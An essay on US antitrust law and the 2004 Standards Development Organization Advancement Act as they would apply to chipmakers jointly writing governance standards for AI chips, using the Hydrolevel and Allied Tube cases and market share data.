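# The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act as a model for governance standards on AI chips

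## Why antitrust law matters to a shared standard for AI chips

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 (the 2004 Act) is a US federal law that limits the antitrust liability of organizations that write technical standards. Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, bars companies from restraining trade or monopolizing a market. Writing standards can raise antitrust concerns because rival companies have to meet and agree on how their products will work. Congress passed the 2004 Act out of concern that fear of lawsuits would lead standards bodies to cut back on this work.

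Companies that design AI chips could face a similar problem. Researchers have proposed building governance features into these chips or their firmware, the low-level software that runs them. These features would let others check or limit where or how someone uses a chip. If each company built its own version, export officials and auditors would have to learn and trust a different system for each brand. A shared standard would avoid that, but to write one, a few close competitors would have to agree on what their products must do, and possibly on which products to stop selling.

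### Agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because read literally it would cover almost any contract. Section 1 also requires an agreement between separate parties, so it does not cover a chipmaker that decides by itself to add a feature to its own products. Section 2, on monopolization, can still apply if that chipmaker is a dominant firm.

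Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without any proof of their effect. Price fixing is the standard example. If two chipmakers agree not to sell a certain class of chip for less than $30,000, they have broken the law even if $30,000 is a fair price, and showing that the agreement did some good is no defense.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs actual harms and benefits to competition. Suppose the same two chipmakers agree on the shape of the connector that joins their chips to a server. Buyers can mix brands, but a third maker with a different connector may lose sales. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described the inquiry in three steps. The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition in a defined market. The defendants may then show a benefit to competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win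 by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Most plaintiffs fail at the first step, so the choice of test often decides the case.

Two older rulings matter for a chip standard justified on public safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason covers effects on competition, not the general public good. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused its burner a seal of approval and that member utilities then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The Court allowed the claim to proceed as a per se violation. Later decisions narrowed the per se treatment of boycotts, but a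 standard that companies back with a joint refusal to deal still carries more antitrust risk than one buyers can ignore.

### What a losing defendant pays

Both the government and private parties can enforce the Sherman Act. Anyone whose business or property suffers from a violation can sue and recover treble damages (three times the proven loss) plus legal fees. Liability is joint and several, so a plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one defendant.

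Suppose five companies write a standard together, and a court finds that it unlawfully excluded a start-up. The start-up proves a loss of $100 million, which is tripled to a judgment of $300 million. If four of the companies settled early for $10 million each, the fifth owes the remaining $260 million. Under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), federal antitrust law gives it no right to make the others contribute. A participant with a minor part in the work can therefore owe most of the damages. This risk puts heavy pressure on defendants to settle even weak claims, and it gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep their engineers out of standards work altogether. The 2004 Act limits recovery from some defendants to single damages, here $100 million.

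### What standards do for buyers, and to rivals

A technical standard is a common specification for a product or process. Topic (2007), in *The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*, sorts standards by purpose. Interchangeability standards let products from different makers work together, as electrical plugs and outlets do. Quality and safety standards set a threshold that a product must reach. Other standards define terminology, package sizes or test methods. A governance feature would probably need several kinds of standard: a common format for the chip's report, a minimum resistance to tampering, and a test to show that a chip has both.

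Competitors write standards together largely because of network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it or something compatible with it. A telephone, for example, is worth more when there are more people to call. As a network grows, other companies start making compatible equipment, and manufacturers save money through longer production runs. Quality standards can also help a new company, because it knows there will be customers for a product that meets the standard.

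The same agreement can keep a rival out. Topic contrasts specification standards, which might require piping of a certain thickness, with performance standards, which might require piping to withstand a certain pressure. A maker with a new material could meet the performance standard but fail the specification standard. Similarly, a rule that every chip must contain one particular security module would favor whoever already makes that module. A rule that every chip must prove its location to a stated accuracy would leave the method open, although Topic notes that performance is generally more expensive to test.

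Standards can also help a cartel, because companies that fix prices can police one another more easily when their products are alike. A standard set too early in a product's life can also keep better designs from being developed. This risk applies fairly strongly to governance features, because several of them do not exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and rates on-chip metering, which would count the operations a chip performs, as still needing research and development.

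### Formal standards bodies and consortia

Formal standards bodies, such as IEEE, the engineers' association that maintains the Wi-Fi standard, follow published procedures that are open to interested parties. Consortia, such as the USB Implementers Forum, are groups of companies that write specifications under their own membership rules. They can choose their members, charge fees that small companies struggle to pay and reserve board seats for their founders. This tends to make them faster but also easier for a few firms to steer.

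The usual yardstick for a formal body comes from Circular A-119, in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A voluntary consensus standard is one that a body with five attributes has developed or adopted. OMB (2016) defines the attributes roughly as follows:

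- Openness: interested parties have meaningful opportunities to take part without discrimination, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice of meetings and enough time to review drafts, lets participants see each other's objections, and has a fair way to resolve conflicts.
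- Appeals process: someone impartial hears procedural appeals.
- Consensus: participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

If a standard includes patented technology, OMB also requires the body's rules to make the owner license it on non-discriminatory terms, either free or for a reasonable royalty. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible. Agencies may use standards from outside this process when no suitable consensus standard exists. But OMB's *Circular No. A-119* (1998), the version in force when Congress passed the 2004 Act, already placed industry and company standards under a separate heading.

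*Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces the attributes to antitrust law, international trade law, public procurement rules and the norms of the standards bodies themselves. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards developers, has set numerical limits for balance. Historically, no interest category could hold more than one-third of the seats on a group writing safety-related standards, or a majority on a group writing other standards (ANSI, 2021), so a committee made up only of chipmakers would exceed either limit.

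An organization may have "standards" in its name and still not qualify under the 2004 Act. Contreras (2019) describes a lawsuit by NSS Labs, a company that tested security software, against the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. The defense argued that the Act ruled out per se liability. The Justice Department told the court not to dismiss the claim on that basis, because whether the organization qualified under the Act was a question of fact.

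### What the chip features are for

Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner or exporter says it is. Its main purpose is to support US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other destinations but give officials few ways to track chips after they are sold. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point to evidence of large-scale diversion and argue that chips able to report their location would let honest owners show cheaply that they still have what they bought. Reliable location reports could also help chipmakers, because they would weaken the case for extending export controls to third countries over smuggling concerns.

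Usage attestation is a signed report from a chip about its identity, its software or the work it has done, which outsiders can check instead of trusting a company's own account. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, yet Ansari finds that regulators still rely on the figures developers report. Attestation could let an auditor confirm such a figure without seeing the model or its training data. O'Gara and colleagues also see a use in international agreements, where each side may hold back only if it can verify that the other is doing the same.

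### A market of five makers

Very few companies would need to agree on a shared standard. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares shipments in the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's computing power as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Maker | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
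| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

*Shares other than Nvidia's are calculated from the shipment figures.*

These numbers are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that uses the same unit, notes that chip companies do not consistently disclose sales and that most of its own estimates have a range of about a factor of two. Even so, the market is clearly concentrated. US antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. These five companies score about 4,800, and the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

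More recent estimates of Nvidia's share depend on what they measure. In November 2026, Koh's *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* cited industry estimates of around 80% of the market for high-end data center chips. On the same day, the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* put the company's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. A likely reason is that Google and Amazon have built chips mostly for their own data centers, which adds to computing power but not to ordinary sales. Google is also gaining ground. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of Google's chips doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

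A standard adopted by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon would cover nearly every advanced AI chip outside China. Having so few companies makes joint action easy to organize, but it would also make a court or a competitor suspicious, because those four could exclude almost any other supplier. Jon Peddie Research's *Too many AI chips, too few customers* (2026) reports that the number of AI chip suppliers has grown by 267%, with more than $31 billion invested, but that the number of customers has not kept pace. A small supplier already short of buyers could hardly survive a standard it could not meet.

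The purpose of a governance feature makes the antitrust problem worse. Topic observes that a quality standard loses most of its potential for harm when it only informs buyers and the makers do not agree to stop selling products that fall short. A location standard of that kind would do little against smuggling, because smugglers would buy chips without the feature. To work, the feature has to be on nearly all chips, including those whose buyers would rather not have it. If the makers achieve this by agreement, without a law requiring it, they have agreed to withhold a product that some customers want.

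### Why a maker might not go first

It would be simpler for each company to act alone, since section 1 would then not apply, but the first to move would bear the costs while many of the benefits went to others. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years before enough such chips were in use. Buyers may also see the feature as a defect. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that companies could worry about their trade secrets and that governments could use badly designed mechanisms for surveillance. A buyer with these concerns can choose a rival's chip. In China, domestic suppliers are already taking business from Nvidia, whose share there has dropped below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. If the feature persuaded Washington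 to relax its export controls, competitors that had spent nothing on it might benefit too.

This reasoning is weaker for Nvidia than for the others. Koh notes that companies that build on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, tie their whole codebase to its hardware, so a customer who disliked a new feature could not easily leave. Nvidia also has its own reasons to want such a feature. O'Gara and colleagues mention buyers who breach its terms of service by linking large numbers of its gaming chips together for AI training, and better monitoring could catch them. Nvidia could probably impose a feature on most of the market without asking anyone, while AMD is much less able to do so. Google's position is different because it would be writing rules for checking its own data centers. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025.

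Congress wrote the 2004 Act for nonprofit standards bodies. In the findings that accompany it in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress described hundreds of these bodies, which rely on thousands of volunteers and have little money to defend a lawsuit. It reasoned that they "do not stand to benefit from any antitrust violations" in the standards process. Chipmakers, by contrast, have ample money for lawyers and could profit directly from a standard that raised a rival's costs. It is therefore unclear whether a law written for neutral standards bodies suits a handful of companies that sell the chips.

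## Hydrolevel (1982): a standards body pays for what its volunteers did

Standards bodies had a specific reason to fear lawsuits. In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held a nonprofit engineering society liable under antitrust law for a scheme that two of its volunteers had carried out to benefit a manufacturer. The dispute was about a two-paragraph letter explaining the society's standard, and nobody in the case objected to the text of the standard itself.

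### A question about a boiler part

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes more than 400 codes and standards. Volunteers, many of them from the affected industries, do most of the writing and interpreting. The codes are only advisory, but governments often turn them into law, and 46 states had adopted the society's Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. A manufacturer whose product did not meet that code was at a great disadvantage.

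One part of the code deals with the low-water fuel cutoff, a safety device for heating boilers. A boiler with too little water can overheat and even explode, so the device stops the fuel when the water gets low. The code required the cutoff to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, the gauge on the outside of the boiler that shows the water level.

McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated this market for decades with a floating bulb that sank with the water and tripped a switch. In 1965 a small company, Hydrolevel, began making a fixed probe instead. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so the surface kept dipping below the probe even when the boiler had plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a time delay that let the fuel flow for another 60 to 90 seconds. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought M&M's product for years, decided to switch to Hydrolevel's.

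John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurance company. In March 1971 the two men met with M&M's president and head of sales. (The conglomerate ITT had just bought control of Hartford, and it acquired M&M later that year.) The group decided to send ASME a letter asking whether the code allowed a time delay, and James and Hardin worded it to get a negative answer.

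The letter's wording appears in the Second Circuit's ruling, *Hydrolevel Corporation v. the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981). The letter asked whether the cutoff had to operate immediately when the water reached the lowest visible point, or could operate after a delay, at some point below that. It left out the obvious solution of mounting the probe higher, so that the fuel would stop in time even with the delay.

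M&M's head of sales signed the letter, so James's name was not on it. ASME's staff secretary for the boiler committee passed it to Hardin, as he did with any question that a form letter could not answer. Under ASME's procedures, a subcommittee chairman could answer alone if he treated his reply as an "unofficial communication". Hardin did so, answering a question he had helped to write. He wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The secretary signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery on April 29, 1971.

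M&M put a copy in a booklet for its salesmen called "The Opposition—Who They Are, How to Beat Them", along with a message that any time delay would violate the code. Hydrolevel found out in early 1972 from a former customer and demanded a correction. That June, ASME wrote back that the code did not prohibit time delays, but Hydrolevel still met resistance from buyers.

In 1974, after the Wall Street Journal reported on the affair, an ASME committee investigated and concluded that the society's officials had acted properly. James's part in drafting the question came out only in March 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. He also admitted destroying his correspondence with Hardin. Hydrolevel sued ASME, M&M and Hartford that August. Before the trial, it received $86,000 from selling everything it owned except the lawsuit.

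### What the society paid

M&M settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000, which left ASME as the only defendant before the jury. In 1979 the jury found that ASME had conspired to restrain trade and put Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million. The trial judge subtracted the $800,000 in settlements, tripled the rest and entered a judgment of $7.5 million.

The Second Circuit upheld liability but ordered a new trial on damages because it considered the award grossly excessive. Hydrolevel had lost money in each of the six years before the letter and had never reached 1% of the market. Its experts nevertheless assumed it would have won 10 to 25% and projected its losses as far as 1988. The court added that, without further evidence, ASME should pay only for losses up to a reasonable time after its June 1972 correction.

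The appeals court made matters worse for ASME on one point by telling the trial judge to triple the damages before subtracting the settlements. This would have raised the judgment on the first verdict from $7.5 million to $9.1 million. The court reasoned that subtracting the settlements first would take three dollars off the final judgment for every dollar of settlement, giving plaintiffs less reason to settle.

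*ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* (1995), a teaching case study from Texas A&M University, reports that a second jury set the loss at $1.1 million, which was tripled to $3.3 million. Claims for legal fees exceeded $4 million, and the case settled for $4.75 million. These figures may not be exact, since the case study gives M&M's settlement as $750,000 while both courts give $725,000. If they are roughly right, most of what ASME paid came from tripling and legal fees, because the other defendants had already paid $800,000 of the $1.1 million that Hydrolevel actually lost.

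### Why the society was liable

Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and ASME as an organization had not knowingly agreed to anything. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore relied on agency law, the rules on when an organization must answer for people who act on its behalf, called agents. An agent has actual authority to do what the organization has told or allowed him to do. He has apparent authority when the organization's own words or conduct lead outsiders to reasonably believe that he speaks for it. Nobody at ASME had authorized Hardin to mislead boiler buyers, but ASME had made him chairman, given him the job of answering questions and sent out his answer on its letterhead, so buyers took it as ASME's view.

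Courts had already applied this rule to fraud. In *Gleason v. Seaboard Air Line Railway* (1929), a railroad employee cheated a customer with a forged shipping document, and the railroad was liable even though the employee had acted only for himself. The majority in *Hydrolevel* saw no reason to give antitrust victims less protection than fraud victims, because ASME's reputation made the scheme work.

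ASME proposed two narrower rules. Under the first, a standards body would be liable only if it had ratified its volunteers' acts, meaning that it had approved or adopted them. The Court objected that a body could then escape liability by staying ignorant, which would encourage it to supervise its volunteers as little as possible.

The second rule would require the volunteers to have intended to benefit the society. At oral argument in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), ASME's lawyer told the justices that the society had gained nothing "except this lawsuit, which is expensive". The Court considered this irrelevant. A competitor loses the same sales no matter whom the volunteer meant to help, and a standards body most needs to watch the volunteers who serve their employers. The evidence included a 1973 recommendation by an M&M executive that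 the company keep James on, citing his "skill in influencing the various code making bodies" in favor of its products.

The Court could have held ASME liable without relying on apparent authority. At ASME's suggestion, the trial judge had instructed the jury to find the society liable only if it had ratified the volunteers' acts or if they had been pursuing its interests, and the jury still found it liable. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result only for this reason, so the vote was 6–3 against ASME but 5–4 for the apparent authority rule. *Apparent Authority in Antitrust Law and Ruminations on a New Antitrust Theory* (Colton, 1984) argues that the Court should have relied on ratification alone.

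### The dissent

Justice Powell, joined by Justices White and Rehnquist, accepted that antitrust law applies to nonprofits but objected that the majority had made them strictly liable, meaning liable without any fault of their own. He knew of no earlier antitrust case that had imposed treble damages on any organization, commercial or not, based on apparent authority alone. Treble damages are partly a punishment, and traditional agency law did not punish an organization for a disloyal agent's acts unless the organization had taken part in them. Powell also thought the ruling punished the wrong party. M&M, the main beneficiary of the scheme, had settled for $725,000, while ASME faced a judgment ten times as large.

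He also doubted that a standards body could protect itself. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and it might stop answering them. He warned that under the majority's rule ASME would be liable even if a building employee stole its stationery and gave it to M&M.

The majority replied that treble damages also compensate victims and deter violations. ASME's nonprofit status did not change this, because the society earned fees, prestige and influence from its codes. It was also the only party that could supervise all of its volunteers. In response to the objection that plaintiffs would sue the wrong party, the majority expected most of them to prefer suing a company, which has more money than a nonprofit and gets less sympathy from a jury.

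Powell's stationery example probably goes too far. As Colton explains, apparent authority must come from the organization's own words or actions, and ASME would have done nothing to present a thief as its spokesman. The majority also had some evidence that prevention was possible. After the affair, ASME began publishing its interpretations, and in a few cases a review led it to correct technical errors. A second engineer reading Hardin's reply might well have noticed the gap in its logic. Colton answers that no procedure can reliably stop volunteers who hide a conspiracy from their own organization.

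Powell's complaint about fairness is harder to dismiss. ASME paid more than six times as much as M&M, although the Second Circuit had called M&M and Hartford "far more culpable". Congress later let standards bodies limit this kind of liability to single damages by notifying the government of their work. ASME has done so, and the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to The National Cooperative Research And Production Act of 1993* records that it updated its notification in January 2018.

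### What the ruling left open

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to set the outer limits of the new rule. It noted that nobody was challenging a good-faith interpretation "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations". This suggests that an honest safety ruling would get more favorable treatment, but it does not guarantee immunity. The Court had rejected a public safety defense in *Professional Engineers* four years earlier. The *Hydrolevel* opinion does not mention national security, the main argument for location verification.

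### Interpretation and certification

The boiler code was close to what Topic calls a performance standard. It specified when the fuel had to be cut off and largely left the method to the manufacturer. Hydrolevel's probe could meet the code if the installer mounted the probe high enough. But such a standard may need more interpretation, because someone has to decide whether each new method qualifies, and this gives the person who answers those questions a lot of power.

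The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose a standard requires every chip to report its location "regularly", and a start-up's chip reports only when it reconnects to a network. A larger competitor asks the standards body whether that is regular enough, and the volunteer who answers works for that competitor. If he says no, cloud companies and export officials may avoid the start-up's chip, even though the standard never mentions that chip.

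Colton considers this danger overstated. Interpreting a standard is different from certifying that a product meets it, and an independent body such as a testing laboratory normally does the certifying. He argues that companies in the boiler trade should have known that Hardin's letter was only technical advice and given it less weight. But M&M's salesmen presented the letter as a verdict on a competitor's product, and at least some buyers seem to have believed them.

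Certification carries its own antitrust risks, and a program for certifying chips would face them too. In 1970 the US government sued ASME over the stamp that manufacturers put on boilers to certify that the boilers meet the code. The case ended in a consent judgment from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *United States of America v. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1972). Without admitting any violation, ASME agreed to let foreign manufacturers qualify for the stamp on an equal basis with domestic ones, with inspections to the same standards and at the same rates.

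ASME also changed how it answers questions. According to *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp*, at least five people must now review an interpretation before it goes out, up from two. ASME publishes its replies to non-routine questions, tells readers that they can appeal, and makes staff and committee volunteers sign a pledge to follow its conflict-of-interest guidelines. ASME's committee meetings were public, but that alone did not protect Hydrolevel, because Hardin's "unofficial" reply went out without a meeting. The subcommittee discussed it only in May 1972, more than a year later, after Hydrolevel had complained.

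## Allied Tube (1988): packing the vote, and the limits of the right to lobby

In *Hydrolevel*, a standards body was held liable for the actions of its volunteers. Six years later, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned a company's own conduct inside a standards body. The company argued that antitrust law did not apply, because governments were almost certain to turn the standard into law and companies have a right to lobby governments. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defense by a vote of 7–2.

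### A vote on plastic conduit

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, had more than 31,500 members at the time, including manufacturers, unions, insurers and firefighters. Every three years it revises its National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code*, for example, adopts the 1999 edition as the city's minimum requirements, subject to local amendments. Testing laboratories, insurers and electrical inspectors also rely on the code, so a product it leaves out is hard to sell even where the product is legal.

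The code covers conduit, the hollow tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. In 1980 almost all conduit was steel. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, had developed a plastic version that it said was more flexible, cheaper to install and less likely to short-circuit. But there were scientific grounds for concern that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

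Carlon asked the NFPA in 1978 to add plastic conduit to the code. An expert panel rejected the proposal, then approved it in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations. No single interest could hold more than a third of the seats on such a panel. The proposal then went to the 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority would decide and anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

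Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no. Allied recruited 155 people, including a sales director's wife and employees of two divisions that sold no electrical products. The steel companies recruited 230 people in all and spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal. The members sent it back to the panel by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, the steel side would have lost 390 to 164.

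Carlon appealed to the NFPA's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. The 1984 edition of the code allowed plastic conduit in buildings under three stories, and the 1987 edition dropped the height limit.

### What the jury's award covered

Carlon sued in 1981. The jury found that Allied had broken no NFPA rule and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had "subverted" the NFPA's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It set damages for Carlon's lost profits at $3.8 million, which were tripled to $11.4 million.

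The award covered only the harm that exclusion from the code did "of its own force" in the market. Some buyers avoided plastic conduit because it lacked the NFPA's approval, and Allied used that stigma in its own marketing. *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (Lumbard, 1987), the Second Circuit's ruling in the case, explains that Carlon sought damages for sales lost in places where the law allowed plastic conduit and in places that later adopted the 1984 code. Carlon sought nothing for sales it lost because a state or city had made the 1981 code law. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), antitrust law has not applied to restraints that a state itself imposes.

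Carlon therefore gave up recovery for most of its loss, since the Court accepted that the "lion's share" of the harm came from governments adopting the code. It is less clear that the jury could separate the two kinds of harm. At oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied's lawyer insisted that no evidence separated them, and the trial judge had also thought that Carlon's case rested on harm from legislation. But Allied had not challenged the calculation in the Second Circuit, and the justices accepted that court's description of the award.

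### Petitioning immunity

The trial judge set the verdict aside because of petitioning immunity, also called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign to turn the public and lawmakers against truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, even though the railroads wanted to destroy a competitor. It reasoned that representative government depends on people telling officials what they want, and that the First Amendment protects the right to petition. Later cases extended the immunity to petitioning the executive branch, agencies and courts. The immunity does not cover a "sham", meaning conduct that is not genuinely aimed at getting the government to act.

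The trial judge considered the NFPA "akin to a legislature", and adoption figures partly supported this view. Lumbard cites a 1982 survey by Allied of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, which found that 26 had adopted the code word for word and another 19 with amendments. Those that amended it changed an average of only 12 of its 114 articles. Allied argued that governments lacked the expertise to second-guess the NFPA, so the best way to influence electrical law was to influence the code.

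The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this argument had "some force" and that Allied had genuinely wanted to influence legislation, but it refused immunity. It reasoned that no government had given the NFPA any official authority, and that the people who voted on the code were not accountable to the public and many had money at stake. Lumbard had also raised the practical objection that a court would have to decide how many governments must adopt a code, and with how few changes, before its authors counted as a legislature.

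Allied's ultimate aim was political, but that did not make it immune from liability either. Otherwise, competitors could fix a price and escape liability by proposing the same price to a government rate-setter. The Court also pointed out that bribery may sometimes be the most effective way to influence an official, and nobody thinks bribery is protected for that reason.

The most important difference from *Noerr* was that Allied had organized the vote itself, while the railroads had only tried to persuade people who would decide for themselves. The NFPA's members included companies that made, distributed and bought conduit, so a vote to exclude a product was partly an implicit agreement not to trade in it. The Court called this "commercial activity with a political impact".

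The holding is fairly narrow. At least when a party with an economic interest exercises decision-making authority over a product standard in a private association of market participants, that party has no petitioning immunity for the effect the standard has in the market by its own force. The Court called the case "close to the line" and left the jury's verdict standing without ruling on whether Allied had violated the Sherman Act.

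Allied could still have lobbied states and cities jointly with its competitors, run a publicity campaign, or argued its safety case to the NFPA with accurate evidence. The government had taken a similar position in the Second Circuit, where Ginsburg, Cannon and colleagues wrote in *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* that giving a standards body accurate technical information about a competitor's product would generally be lawful under the rule of reason.

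### Why following the rules was no defense

Allied argued that it should be protected because it had followed the letter of the NFPA's rules. The Court disagreed because antitrust law tolerates standard-setting among competitors only on the understanding that it will be nonpartisan and benefit competition. An association cannot make its members' conduct lawful by adopting weak rules. Allied's lawyer conceded that there would be no immunity if the NFPA had given steel makers a veto over changes to the code.

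The Court looked for standards based on "the merits of objective expert judgments", and for procedures that keep members with a financial interest from biasing the result. It did not list those procedures. The NFPA already had several safeguards: its panels were balanced, it published proposals for comment, and a losing party could appeal more than once. According to Allied's lawyer, the jury found that Carlon had received a full and effective appeal. The weak point was the open vote at the annual meeting, where the limit on panel seats did not apply. The NFPA later changed its rules to prevent a repeat.

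At oral argument, several justices asked how a company could know when it had gone too far. Justice Scalia asked about a company that merely telephoned its allies among the existing members and urged them to attend. Carlon's lawyer thought this would probably be lawful. Chief Justice Rehnquist asked for a cutoff, and the lawyer replied that there would have been no lawsuit if the steel companies normally brought five people and had brought ten this time. Scalia worried that participants needed to know in advance what would expose them to treble damages. He and Rehnquist both joined the majority opinion, which set no numerical limit.

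### The dissent

Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, thought Allied had a better claim to immunity than the railroads in *Noerr*, because the NFPA had in effect drafted the legislation, while the railroads had hoped a broad campaign would move some lawmakers. If state legislatures wrote their own electrical codes, steel companies could testify together against plastic conduit with full immunity, whatever their motives. White also complained that the majority's test, the "context and nature" of the activity, would give lower courts no real guidance.

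He worried most that the ruling would discourage useful work. More than 400 private organizations were writing codes and standards, and governments depended on them. A safety standard will always exclude some products. If Allied had brought no recruits and persuaded the NFPA in good faith that plastic conduit was dangerous, Carlon would have suffered the same loss and could have brought the same suit. Companies would therefore hesitate to speak up. Excluding them from the vote would not help either, because the people who understand a product best are mostly those who design, make and sell it.

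The majority answered that its holding covered the exercise of decision-making authority, not efforts to persuade, and that many standards bodies consist of experts with no economic interest in suppressing competition. That answer protects a company that only argues its case, but gives less protection to one that also votes, as companies do in many industry bodies. A company that votes would still win under the rule of reason if the standard did no unreasonable harm to competition, but it might have to prove that at trial.

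White would have granted immunity and relied on the sham exception to catch flagrant abuse. The majority found this no clearer. Allied's conduct was not a sham in the ordinary sense, because Allied really did want the government to act. Yet the Ninth Circuit, whose reasoning White preferred, had said that vote-packing like Allied's was a sham.

### When the government causes the harm

Calkins (1988), in *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment*, thought the ruling created new uncertainties but might resolve some of the doctrine's inconsistencies, because it separated the harm that petitioning causes directly from the harm caused by the government action it seeks. The distinction decided a later case in which the defendant had arguably behaved worse than Allied.

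Sessions Tank Liners repaired leaking underground tanks by coating their insides with epoxy, which was cheaper than replacing them. Joor Manufacturing sold new steel tanks. Joor's president, Howard Robbins, volunteered for a subcommittee of the Western Fire Chiefs Association, which publishes a model fire code. He told the other members that lining a tank would void its safety certification, which he knew to be false. The subcommittee voted unanimously to require the removal of leaking tanks. The association adopted the provision in 1981, and trial judge Pfaelzer described it as effectively a ban on tank lining. Fire officials in many places began refusing permits, and Sessions's business fell sharply.

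Pfaelzer held Joor liable, relying on *Allied Tube*. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc* (Canby, 1994), explaining that Sessions had not shown that it lost any customers in places that still allowed tank lining. All the losses it proved came from officials who denied permits. To hold Joor liable for those losses, a court would have to work out why each official had refused, and petitioning immunity exists partly to keep courts out of that inquiry. Robbins's false statements made no difference, because immunity for harm that a government imposes does not depend on whether the lobbying was honest.

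Some cities had never formally enacted the fire code, but their officials enforced it anyway by withholding permits. Canby treated those refusals as government action too.

Other decisions make the line less clear. Writing for the Federal Trade Commission in *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California*, Muris refused at an early stage to give immunity to an oil company accused of making false statements to get a government body to issue standards that gave it market power. So a company that misleads regulators cannot count on Canby's rule to protect it.

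Courts have also disagreed with the government about harm from stigma. The Massachusetts School of Law sued the American Bar Association after being denied accreditation, which most states require before a school's graduates can take the bar exam. The Department of Justice argued in a brief that the trial court should have judged the school's claim that the denial stigmatized it under the rule of reason. In 1997 the Third Circuit instead treated the stigma as incidental to the association's petitioning of the states, so the association was immune from antitrust liability for it.

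### Standards that may become law

Under these cases, companies that write a standard can be immune from liability for some of the losses it causes and exposed to liability for others. A proposed US mandate for location verification could put chipmakers in this position. Suppose several of them write a location standard together, and the government then makes it a condition for exporting AI chips. A start-up whose chip does not meet the standard loses $50 million in export sales that the rule forbids, and $20 million in domestic sales because cloud companies prefer chips that comply. If the chipmakers voted on the standard themselves, the start-up could sue them for the $20 million, tripled to $60 million, but it would probably recover nothing for the $50 million in lost exports.

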